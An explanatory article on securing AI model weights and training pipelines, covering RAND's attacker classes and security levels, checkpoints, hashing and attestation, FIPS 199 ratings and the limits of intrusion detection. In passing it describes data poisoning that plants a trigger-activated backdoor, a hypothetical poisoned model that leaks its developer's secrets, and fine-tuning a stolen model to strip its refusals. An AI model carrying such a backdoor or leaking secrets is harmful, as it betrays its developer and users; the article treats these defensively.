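# Confidentiality and Integrity Protection for AI Model Weights and Training Pipelines

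## Model weights, training pipelines and the three aims of security

Protecting AI model weights and training pipelines is a branch of information security. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and people involved in producing the weights. Defenders worry about theft, because a thief can copy the weights and the developer cannot recall the copy. They also worry about tampering, because an intruder can change the data, code or weights without the developer noticing before the model is released. Most of the tools against both come from older fields, but AI assets are unusual in how big they are, how many copies exist and who needs access to them.

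### From raw text to an answer

Developers that keep their weights secret also keep most of their pipeline secret, so the best-documented pipelines belong to open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek estimates is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. DeepSeek gives the weights away, so nobody needs to steal them, but a closed developer building a model of this size would have roughly the same assets to protect.

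Training starts with web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. For this run, DeepSeek filtered out templated and machine-generated pages and cut the rest into 33 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, too many to number with two bytes, so at four bytes each the text takes up about 130 terabytes. This fits the rule of thumb in the reference page *storage for LLM training* of a few terabytes per trillion tokens. The pool from which the final text is selected can be larger. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its own pipeline, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens for a main training run on up to 5.9 trillion.

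Access is broad at this stage. The engineers who write the crawling, filtering and mixing code need to read and change the data. Outsiders also shape the data, because developers often scrape public sources or buy from commercial aggregators, as the American research institute RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

The training run then feeds the tokens through the model and adjusts its weights, which technical papers call parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them. Training Olmo's much smaller model, with 32 billion weights, still took about 56 days, including time lost to crashes, on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors.

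Crashes are routine. The machines in a training cluster normally work on one set of weights in lockstep, so a single broken component stalls the lot. The remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state from which the run can resume. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, recommends about 20 checkpoints between expected failures. For a cluster of 16,000 processors that means one every 9.3 minutes, and for 100,000 processors one every minute and a half. (MLCommons describes the effect of cluster size as exponential. Its own figures rise in plain proportion to the number of processors, which is also what independent failures would give.)

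A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the optimizer state (running figures that steer each adjustment), the state of the random number generator and some metadata, according to SNIA (2026), a trade association for data storage. The optimizer state usually takes up most of the space. In the MLCommons benchmark, a model with a trillion weights has a 15-terabyte checkpoint, including 13.2 terabytes of optimizer state, though OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports file systems for supercomputers, gives 18 terabytes for the same model. At the 16 bytes per weight that *storage for LLM training* suggests, a V4-Pro checkpoint would be about 26 terabytes. The true figure is probably lower, since DeepSeek trained most of the weights with Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps less state than the usual one. The training software has to write checkpoints constantly, and people need them to restart a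 run, test a half-trained model or branch off a new one. Anyone who can read a checkpoint can extract the whole model from it.

Training after the main run produces more sets of weights. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model, with its own full set of weights, for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. DeepSeek then trained one final model to imitate the specialists. Olmo's team ran each of these later stages several times with different settings, which also produces related models that somebody has to store or delete.

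DeepSeek stores most of the finished weights at four bits each. Judging by the published layer dimensions, about 1.55 trillion of the 1.6 trillion weights are stored this way, so the whole file should be a little under a terabyte. A checkpoint is perhaps twenty to thirty times larger, and the training text is well over a hundred times larger. A thief who wants a working model would want the finished weights, and their size makes them by far the easiest of these to transfer.

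The inference server, the machine that answers users, loads the weights into memory. It also accumulates another asset, the intermediate results computed from users' requests. DeepSeek's servers save these to disk so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. Users only need to send and receive text, and few staff need to read the weights either. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require free read access, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that runs the model without providing copies.

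Read access to model weights should be limited because each person who has it adds to the risk of a leak. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) records a calculation by Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights. If a chief executive gives 50 employees full read access and is 98% sure of each, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The calculation assumes the 98% figure and treats the 50 people as independent. Even at 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is about 5%.

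### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify failures by which of three aims they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read or copy an asset. Meta lost confidentiality for one of its language models in early 2023, when the weights leaked onto the internet and could not be withdrawn.

Integrity means that an asset changes only in authorised ways and that its owner can detect any other change. An attacker could violate it by planting text in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it is given a certain trigger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a variant among the emerging risks, in which the poisoned model collects its developer's secrets and leaks them. Security staff at AI companies worry about this scenario, but it is not a recorded attack.

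Availability means that people can use an asset or service when they need it. It can be lost without an attack. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 processors, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day, according to MLCommons. Frequent checkpoints allow training to resume after a failure without losing much work, but they weaken confidentiality somewhat because each is another complete copy of the weights.

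### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is commonly 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of a terabyte of weights produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A developer who records the hash when saving a checkpoint can compute it again later to check whether the file has changed. The check fails if an intruder can rewrite both the file and the recorded hash.

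A digital signature closes that gap. The developer combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's owner approved exactly this file. A valid signature is evidence of where a file came from, but the owner may have signed a file that was already compromised. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, intruders planted a backdoor in a software company's updates before the company signed them, so the updates passed customers' signature checks and 18,000 organisations installed them.

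Remote attestation applies the same idea to a running machine. As a server starts, its security hardware hashes each piece of software that loads, then signs the results with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote party compares this signed report with the values it expects. If they differ, it can withhold secrets such as the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation does not detect bugs in approved software.

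Defences also differ in when they act. Prevention stops an action before it happens, for example by withholding the key from a server that fails attestation. Detection catches the action under way or soon after, while a response can still limit the harm. Auditing reconstructs it later from records. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access and had copied very large amounts of information by the time anyone could audit the damage.

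### Attackers and the five security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on who is coming. RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. To each it matches a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 definitions, which come down to this:

| Class | Resources behind one operation | Matching level |
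|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no prior access | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools but no prior access | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
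| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

Each level is defined by the attackers a system would probably stop, so a system is at SL3 if it would probably stop an OC3 attacker, whatever defences it uses. RAND also lists measures for each level, as a benchmark for security teams and explicitly not as a compliance standard. To draw up the lists, its researchers interviewed 32 experts and collected 38 methods of getting at model weights. They scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, mostly assuming that the victim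 was an average technology company. They generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters.

Each score describes a single attempt, but some attackers can make many. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A company's claim to meet SL2 also doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to include them.

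The upper levels of the scale are less well supported than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed considerably about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts also said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so there is little open evidence to settle the disagreement.

### What the scale covers

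The 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that the integrity and availability of models matter but leaves them out of scope, and its list of attacks omits data poisoning. It recommends some integrity checks, but as a way to detect theft. A developer's claim to meet SL4, even if true, therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the model.

RAND focused on weights partly because of their value. They embody everything that went into the training run, which by the estimates it cites cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays under half a cent per thousand tokens to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training, but might infer it from the structure of the weights. The developer can no longer monitor a stolen copy,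 and a little further training can stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

The other reason was that weights are more practical to protect. An engineer can memorize a description of the architecture, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Training data is often public or on sale, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are large, and few people need to read them.

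The argument from size looks weaker now than it did in 2024, when RAND described frontier models as terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially. V4-Pro, which stores most of its weights at four bits, would fit on a pocket drive. The leading closed models may be bigger, but their makers do not publish the figures. The argument from access has held up better because it depends on how people use a model rather than its size.

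On 20 July 2026 RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights, which were part of what it had set aside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, from a new architecture to a better way of cleaning data. Stolen weights give an attacker one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the attacker trains afterwards, provided the attacker has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Insights are also much harder to protect, because weights can be kept on a few servers but insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a short conversation is sometimes enough to reveal one.

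The 2026 study, which drew on the help of 20 experts, identifies 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new to RAND's framework, including indiscreet talk by former employees and people reading over someone's shoulder. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what their job requires. At the second insight level this is an informal need-to-know practice, and by the fifth nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That rule is hard on researchers, who often have to combine ideas from several areas, and the experts disagreed about whether the protection would justify the lost productivity. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Both scales measure protection against theft, and neither RAND study offers a matching scale for integrity.

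## How the priorities differ from availability-focused defence

Much everyday security work aims to keep something running, such as a website, a payment system or a power station. AI developers need the same methods for the services they sell, but those methods do little to stop a thief from copying weights, and some make copying easier.

### The tools for staying up

Redundancy means running spare copies of whatever might fail. If each server is down 1% of the time and failures are independent, two servers are down together 0.01% of the time, and three 0.0001% of the time. Failover switches the work to a spare when the main machine stops responding. In a denial-of-service attack, attackers send so many requests that real users can't get through, and traffic filtering drops the surplus before it reaches the servers. Under an uptime contract, a provider that promises 99.9% availability can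 be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before it owes its customers refunds.

Tools designed to keep a service available don't protect its secrets. A denial-of-service filter inspects incoming traffic, so it misses stolen weights leaving the network. An uptime contract also gives the provider a reason to avoid outages every month, but doesn't penalize it for a theft that nobody has noticed. RAND saw a similar bias among software vendors. They often keep supporting old, insecure protocols for customers with out-of-date devices, because cutting those customers off costs revenue immediately and weak security usually doesn't.

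Redundancy protects a file against loss but makes it easier to steal. Suppose that each year a developer has a 1% chance of losing any given copy to a fault, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing it. With three independent copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance that the thief gets at least one is about 3%. Each further copy divides the risk of loss by a hundred and adds almost a percentage point to the risk of theft. Some copies are also usually less well guarded than others, and the thief may only need to steal the least guarded one.

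### Why industrial plants put operation first

The best case for putting availability first comes from operational technology (OT), the computers that open valves, run turbines and switch power lines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares these systems with office IT. Office staff can reboot a faulty server with little risk, but many industrial processes run continuously, so a reboot may be unacceptable and engineers have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Security updates have to wait for those outages and for tests by both the vendor and the plant. The equipment often stays in use for 10 to 15 years, and some of it is too limited to run modern security software.

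NIST puts human safety first in such systems and protection of the process second. It considers a security measure unacceptable if it impairs safety. Access control, for example, should be strict but must not hinder an operator who has to act in an emergency.

The main international standards for industrial control, the IEC 62443 series, take a similar view. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry overview of the series, treats cybersecurity, like safety, integrity and reliability, as an essential property of a control system. IEC, which publishes the series, lists seven basic requirements, including system integrity, data confidentiality and resource availability. Availability comes last in that list, but *Introduction to the IEC 62443 Guide for Cyber Systems* gives engineers' usual order of priority as availability, integrity, confidentiality. Its example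 of an integrity failure is a wrong position reading in a turbine's control system, which may cause the unit to shut itself down, so bad data in a plant can lead to an outage almost at once.

Safety and availability can still conflict, since an emergency shutdown protects people by stopping the process. NIST's guidance puts human safety first, while the US Department of Defense's guide to control systems lists it third, after availability and integrity, though that list may not be a strict ranking.

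In NIST's comparison, the confidentiality and integrity of data are the main concerns of office IT. An AI developer that puts them first for its weights is therefore following the usual priorities of office IT, which differ from those of power plants and online services that sell uptime. It is harder to decide how much availability the developer should give up.

### The argument from irreversibility

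The argument for giving up a lot of availability starts from how long each kind of harm lasts. An outage ends when service returns, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights, and a hidden change does harm until someone finds it. A developer should therefore accept outages if they prevent theft and tampering.

To justify an outage, the theft or tampering it prevents must also be much more harmful than the outage itself. Whether it is depends on the asset. The leak of a trivial document is as irreversible as the leak of a model, but nobody would shut down a service to prevent it.

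The claim about outages is the easiest to dispute, because some outages do permanent harm. NIST lists the injury or death of employees and local residents among the possible consequences of an OT incident. An outage at a hospital could also kill patients by delaying their treatment. The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and RAND cites a report that it reached 40% of health care organisations. NotPetya, which wiped data from the machines it infected, cost organisations more than $10 billion by the estimate RAND cites. The argument applies better to an outage of a chatbot that people use to draft emails, but it becomes weaker if hospitals and utilities come to depend on the same chatbot.

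Copying is permanent, which is a bigger problem for weights than for most secrets. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't stop stolen weights from running on any suitable hardware. The harm may fade, though. If open models stay as close behind the best closed ones as DeepSeek estimates, a stolen leading model would be a few months ahead of what anyone can download for free.

Those months could still matter a great deal, especially if the thief uses them to build a better model. A model also tends to stay dangerous longer than it stays commercially valuable. One that can help with a serious cyberattack can still do so after better models appear, at least until defenders catch up. There is little reason to keep weights secret once an equally capable model is public, and none once the developer publishes them. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model.

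Hidden changes don't always do steady harm. A backdoor in a model can sit idle for a year until someone sends the trigger. But the clean-up usually gets harder with time, because the developer may have built other models on the altered one or trained new ones on its output. Unlike theft, tampering is often reversible, but the owner needs a clean copy and a way to tell which copy is clean.

The argument for putting confidentiality ahead of availability is strong for secret weights and weak for a service that people's lives depend on. A developer may have both, sometimes on the same machine.

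### Rating four assets

American federal agencies have a standard way to make these comparisons. They use NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. An agency takes each of the three aims in turn, supposes that it has failed, and grades the harm to its operations, its assets and individuals:

- Low means a limited effect. The organisation can still perform its primary functions, though noticeably less well.
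- Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation may be unable to perform one of its primary functions, or people may die.

NIST's grades measure only impact, leaving the likelihood of an attack to a separate risk assessment. NIST counts the destruction of information as a loss of integrity, so availability covers only disruption of access and use. Public information can be rated "not applicable" for confidentiality, but integrity and availability always get a grade.

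FIPS 199 has no AI examples. Applied to four assets, its definitions give roughly these ratings:

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Public inference service, leaving out its weights | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Openly released model | Not applicable | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
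| Power-grid relay | Moderate | High | High | High |

Theft of unreleased weights rates high because the developer could lose an asset worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Tampering also rates high because every product built on the weights could inherit the change. Availability seems to deserve a moderate rating, because a day without access to the weights slows research but doesn't stop the company from operating. A developer close to a deadline might rate it higher.

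The inference service handles users' requests and the model's replies, so leaks or false answers could do serious harm. The rating would be higher if customers relied on the answers for medical treatment. Availability is rated high because selling access is one of the company's primary functions. For an openly released model, the main worry is that someone replaces the official file with a poisoned one. An outage at one download site matters little if other sites have the same file.

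A relay tells a circuit breaker to open when it senses a fault on a power line. Its ratings follow NIST's worked example of a system that controls power distribution for a large military installation. The sensor data in that example has no confidentiality rating, but its integrity and availability ratings are high. The system's confidentiality rating starts at low because it also handles administrative information, and the managers raise it to moderate because disclosure of system-level information could cause more harm than a low rating reflects.

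FIPS 199 rates a system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each rating is the highest given to any type of information the system holds. An inference server with secret weights in memory therefore rates high on all three. It has to answer public requests all day without ever letting the weights leave the server.

### One grade or three

The last column of the table follows the "high-water mark" rule, under which the highest of a system's three ratings becomes its overall level. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006) requires agencies to apply this rule. NIST publishes one baseline of security controls for each level, and agencies start from the baseline that matches their system's level.

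Under this rule, the unreleased weights, the inference service and the relay are all high-impact systems, so they start from the same baseline even though secrecy matters most for the weights and least for the relay. A developer could end up buying the highest level of continuity protection for a weight store that can tolerate a day offline, and the spare sites and extra copies might make the weights harder to keep secret.

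NIST's reason for the rule is that confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on each other, so a failure in one usually affects the others. That is often true. For example, a thief who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality, and can use the password to alter files or shut the system down. The single grade is also only a starting point. Agencies can tailor the baseline afterwards, so the result depends on how well they tailor it.

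National security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military command, follow a different rule. In *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022), the US government's Committee on National Security Systems adopted the FIPS 199 ratings but rejected the high-water mark. Each system keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which allows 27 combinations instead of three overall levels, and the committee's tables show which of these aims each control supports. For the unreleased weights, controls that support only availability would come from the moderate level, while those for confidentiality and integrity would come from the high level. The committee's stated reasons are that separate ratings allocate controls more precisely and leave less tailoring to do later.

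Rating confidentiality, integrity and availability separately doesn't split the controls into three sets, because a single control may address risks to any combination of the three. CNSS also assumes in its baselines that the organisation has insiders and that advanced attackers may already be in the system. Neither standard binds a private AI company unless a contract or law requires it. A developer that wants to use one would probably do better with the separate ratings, because its assets differ so much from one another.

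### Backups that a thief can carry

The priorities conflict most directly over checkpoints. A developer wants many recent checkpoints for availability, preferably with some at another site in case of fire, but as few as possible for confidentiality. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and considers this a prerequisite for many other controls.

If the developer encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves the cluster, a stolen backup is useless without the key. The developer can then keep as many encrypted copies as it likes and concentrate on protecting the key, which is small enough to lock in a dedicated device. But if the developer loses the key, it can't use the backups either. The usual precaution is a spare key or some other recovery route, which an attacker can also use. RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any such route, so a developer following it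 would accept a small chance of losing its own model in order to remove one way of stealing it.

Protecting integrity also requires keeping older checkpoints, because a developer can undo a change only by returning to a checkpoint saved before it. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes and kept only the latest 20, it would overwrite its last clean one about three hours after an intruder altered the run. Keeping checkpoints for weeks preserves a clean one for longer, but it also creates more copies that a thief could find.

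### Restarting and halting

Automatic restart can help an intruder hide tampering. When a training run crashes, the software loads the latest checkpoint and continues without waiting for an engineer. This is sensible when crashes are as frequent as they were in Meta's Llama 3 run, but if an intruder altered a checkpoint and then caused a crash, the restart would be hard to distinguish from the others. Later checkpoints would all derive from the altered one, and their hashes would look normal because the training software wrote those checkpoints. The developer can reduce this risk by checking each checkpoint against a protected record before loading it and refusing to resume if the check fails, although a faulty check would then stop a healthy run.

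Staff face a similar choice when a security alarm goes off during training. They can halt the run while they investigate or let it continue. Suppose the computing costs *c* dollars an hour, the investigation takes *T* hours, the chance that the alarm is real is *p*, and continuing after a real alarm would allow further damage worth *D*. Halting costs *cT* in any case. Continuing costs nothing if the alarm is false. If it is real, the developer suffers the damage and also has to throw away the work done in the meantime, so the expected cost is *p*(*cT* + *D*). Halting is cheaper when

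*p* > *cT* / (*cT* + *D*).

If a training run costs $100 million over 60 days, or about $70,000 an hour, halting it for a two-hour investigation costs about $140,000. If an alarm suggests that somebody is copying the weights, and losing them would cost $100 million, halting is worth it whenever the chance of a real theft is above about one in 700. Even a fairly unreliable alarm can meet that standard, but ten false alarms a day would stop the run for 20 hours out of 24.

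After an alarm about tampering, by contrast, continuing is the better choice if the developer has a safe earlier checkpoint and releases nothing until the investigation ends. *D* is then close to zero, and the worst result is two wasted hours, which halting would also have wasted. This reasoning fails if the intruder is still inside, because someone who can alter a checkpoint may also be able to delete the clean ones or copy the weights.

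Often the best response is somewhere between stopping the training run and leaving it alone. The developer can cut the cluster's outside connections and lock the old checkpoints while the processors keep working. That causes very little disruption when the whole run is in one building, but it would interrupt a run spread over several sites.

### RAND's rule and the case for availability

RAND takes the clearest position, with security "strongly prioritized over availability" in its SL5 benchmark. In its example, a critical production problem occurs on the isolated network where the weights are stored, and engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if the service stays down longer. In a power plant, NIST would be concerned that such a rule might hamper the people dealing with the emergency.

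The rule is narrower than its wording suggests. It is one of the maintenance measures for SL5, a level RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024. At SL4, RAND asks developers to put leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals and to let the security team resist pressure from other departments. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. RAND also assumed that commercial models need high availability online, and its SL5 requirement for complete isolation exempts weights in production use. It left the question of how to serve the public from an SL5 system to further research.

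Critics of putting secrecy strictly first can also point out that some attackers don't want the weights. A government that is behind in AI might settle for slowing a rival down by knocking its cluster offline or secretly ruining its training runs. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft written with staff from AI companies and security specialists, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect states to want either to acquire advanced capabilities or to prevent rivals from having them. They name confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives for critical assets.

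The main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, where the model's value comes more from work inside the company than from sales to customers. An outage of the public service would then matter less, but an outage of the internal system would matter more because it would stop the research. However, someone else could use a stolen copy to do the same research, so it isn't obvious that availability becomes more important relative to confidentiality overall.

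When the aims conflict, the draft still leans towards secrecy. Thiergart and colleagues would limit how much data can leave the zone that holds the weights, and they acknowledge that this might rule out training across several sites. If so, the developer would lose a way to train larger models, and perhaps the ability to continue elsewhere if one site failed. They list this as an open question and ask for ways to achieve both.

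Availability also depends on an AI cluster's power and cooling equipment. An attacker who shuts down the cooling can stop a training run without touching the weights. The computers that manage this equipment are operational technology, so the industrial order of priorities applies to them. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves these systems to a separate project. A developer has to protect both, and a security team whose experience is in protecting files may not be the right one to decide when it is safe to restart a cooling pump.

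## What counts as real-time monitoring

A developer can only halt a training run or cut off a cluster after learning that something is wrong. People often use "real time" to mean within seconds, but what matters is whether the defender can act before the attacker has done the harm:

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

The security writer Winn Schwartau illustrates this condition with a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. The alarm goes off after one second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, so the robbers have about 121 seconds. If the glass held out for longer than that, the police would get there first. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace the idea to a 1999 work by Schwartau and describe a real case in which the response was too slow. An Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own plane in 2014 and told ground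 control himself, so detection took no effort. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without an escort because the Swiss Air Force didn't start work until 8.

According to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026), a newspaper summary of research by the security company Sophos, attackers launch 88% of ransomware outside working hours. An alert doesn't count as real-time monitoring if no one is on duty to see it, however quickly the system sends it.

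The time to detect and the time to harm both run from the start of the attack, while the time to respond starts at detection. A firewall that takes an intruder three weeks to get through adds three weeks to the time to harm, but if nobody notices the attempts, it also adds three weeks to the time to detect. Obstacles therefore help most when they come after the first sensor, where they can delay harm without delaying detection.

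### Deadlines for theft and tampering

Confidentiality is lost once enough data has left to be useful. For a password, a few bytes are enough. A thief who wants a working model probably needs most of the weights, so the time available to stop the theft depends on the file size and connection speed. If the file is encrypted, the thief also needs the key.

Ordinary companies often miss this deadline. In cases where intruders took data, Sophos (2025) found a median of about 73 hours from the start of the attack to the theft, and another 2.7 hours from the theft to detection. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, intruders went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. The evidence was often in the victims' logs, but staff had to piece it together from separate systems during the attack. Palo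 Alto Networks sells products for responding faster, so it has an interest in that finding.

There are two deadlines for detecting an integrity violation. One comes when the developer first uses the altered asset, for example when a training run reads a poisoned document or a server loads a changed set of weights. Until then, the developer can replace the asset and lose very little. The other comes when the developer loses its last clean copy. Between the two, it can still restore the asset but has to deal with whatever the altered version did. After the second, it has to rebuild the asset or keep using one it can't trust. A developer that keeps only its latest 20 checkpoints could reach the second deadline in about three hours, as in the earlier example.

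People usually notice an availability failure at once, because something they were using stops. The main exception is a backup that no longer works, which may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Copying of weights is harder to notice, because the developer still has them and they work exactly as before. An altered model also keeps answering questions, and may answer nearly all of them normally.

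The attacker's motives also affect how victims learn of an intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard about the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom demand, compared with 10% of other cases. A spy who has copied a model has no reason to tell anyone. Even ransomware gangs stay quiet until they are ready. They had been inside for a median of nine days before the victim knew.

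### Four ways to notice an attack

Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attacks, such as a piece of malware or a sequence of commands. It works well for attacks that someone has already described but poorly for new ones. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), reports that in tests for the US military research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. Broader signatures catch more variants of an attack but also flag more harmless activity. An attacker can buy a commercial detector and adjust an attack until the detector misses it.

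Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks and insiders who misuse their legitimate access. For example, it might flag a researcher who usually reads one checkpoint a week and suddenly reads forty. It will probably miss theft by a researcher who normally reads forty a week. An intruder can also change behaviour gradually, so that the detector eventually classifies the theft as normal.

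Mandiant's investigators often find intruders using the victim's own administrative tools, so signature detection has little to match. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its annual findings, Kutscher (2026) therefore urges defenders to rely less on fixed indicators and more on models of normal behaviour. But anomaly detectors tend to raise more false alarms than signature detectors.

Comparison with a known good state, such as checking a file's hash against a protected record, examines the asset itself rather than behaviour. It detects any change, including one made by a new method, and rarely gives a false alarm if staff record their authorised changes. It can't detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change it, or a change made before the record existed. A training run is harder to check than a finished model, because its weights are supposed to change and nobody knows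 in advance what the next checkpoint should contain.

A decoy is a file, account or server that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a folder of random numbers named after an unreleased model. Almost any access to it is suspicious, apart from the occasional backup program or curious employee. But a decoy only catches people who touch it, so an insider who knows where the real weights are can avoid it.

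### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson's paper explains why a detector that looks accurate can be nearly useless. Suppose that a developer's systems log ten million events a day and one of them is malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If *b* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

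*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms and 0.99 real ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours a day. A team that can check 100 a day, picked at random, has about a 1% chance of reaching the real one on the day it arrives. False alarms therefore delay the response as well as wasting effort.

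Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in ten million.

Axelsson's example is a small office with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With one false alarm per 100,000 events and a 70% detection rate, 58% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Several of the detectors he reviewed gave ten to a thousand times as many false alarms as he thought acceptable, and the anomaly detectors generally did worst. Those systems date from the 1990s, so their results are weak evidence about current products, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

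He had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that if half of a device's alarms are false, most operators have stopped trusting it.

A developer can improve the odds a great deal by monitoring less. Most of the ten million events have nothing to do with the weights. If the detector looks only at the servers that hold them, and the malicious event happens there, the same error rates give very different results:

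| Events monitored per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | About half |

This is a strong argument for keeping weights on a few servers that few people use. However, the detector no longer covers the rest of the network, so it will miss a thief who finds a forgotten copy on a test machine. It may also miss the early signs of an intrusion, which often appear on an employee's laptop long before anyone touches the weights.

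One malicious event a day is also a high estimate for something as rare as model theft. If theft happens once a year, even the narrowest row gives about 365 false alarms for each real one. Those alarms would still justify halting the training run in the earlier example, where the threshold was about one in 700, but alarms from the full ten million events wouldn't.

Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies rules for how long to wait after an alarm, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Waiting is reasonable if the attacker still needs days to finish, but if the theft takes an hour, waiting may use up all the time available to stop it.

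### How long intruders go unnoticed

The usual measure of detection speed is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a system before anyone detects the intrusion. Mandiant's global median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but down from the 416 it reported for 2011. The 2025 median was 9 days when victims detected the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider, such as the police, alerted them.

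Victims discovered 41.5% of intrusions within a week, but nearly 12% lasted more than six months. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false identities. These two groups are probably a better guide to weight theft than the overall median, because a state that wants a model would also try to stay hidden. Mandiant's industry breakdown does not list AI developers separately.

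The figures come from more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's own investigations, so they cover only organisations that called it in. They also leave out intruders nobody has found, which makes dwell time look shorter than it is by an unknown amount. For the same reason, a higher median isn't always bad news. Mandiant attributes the 2025 rise largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, and the median would also have risen if defenders had become better at finding such cases.

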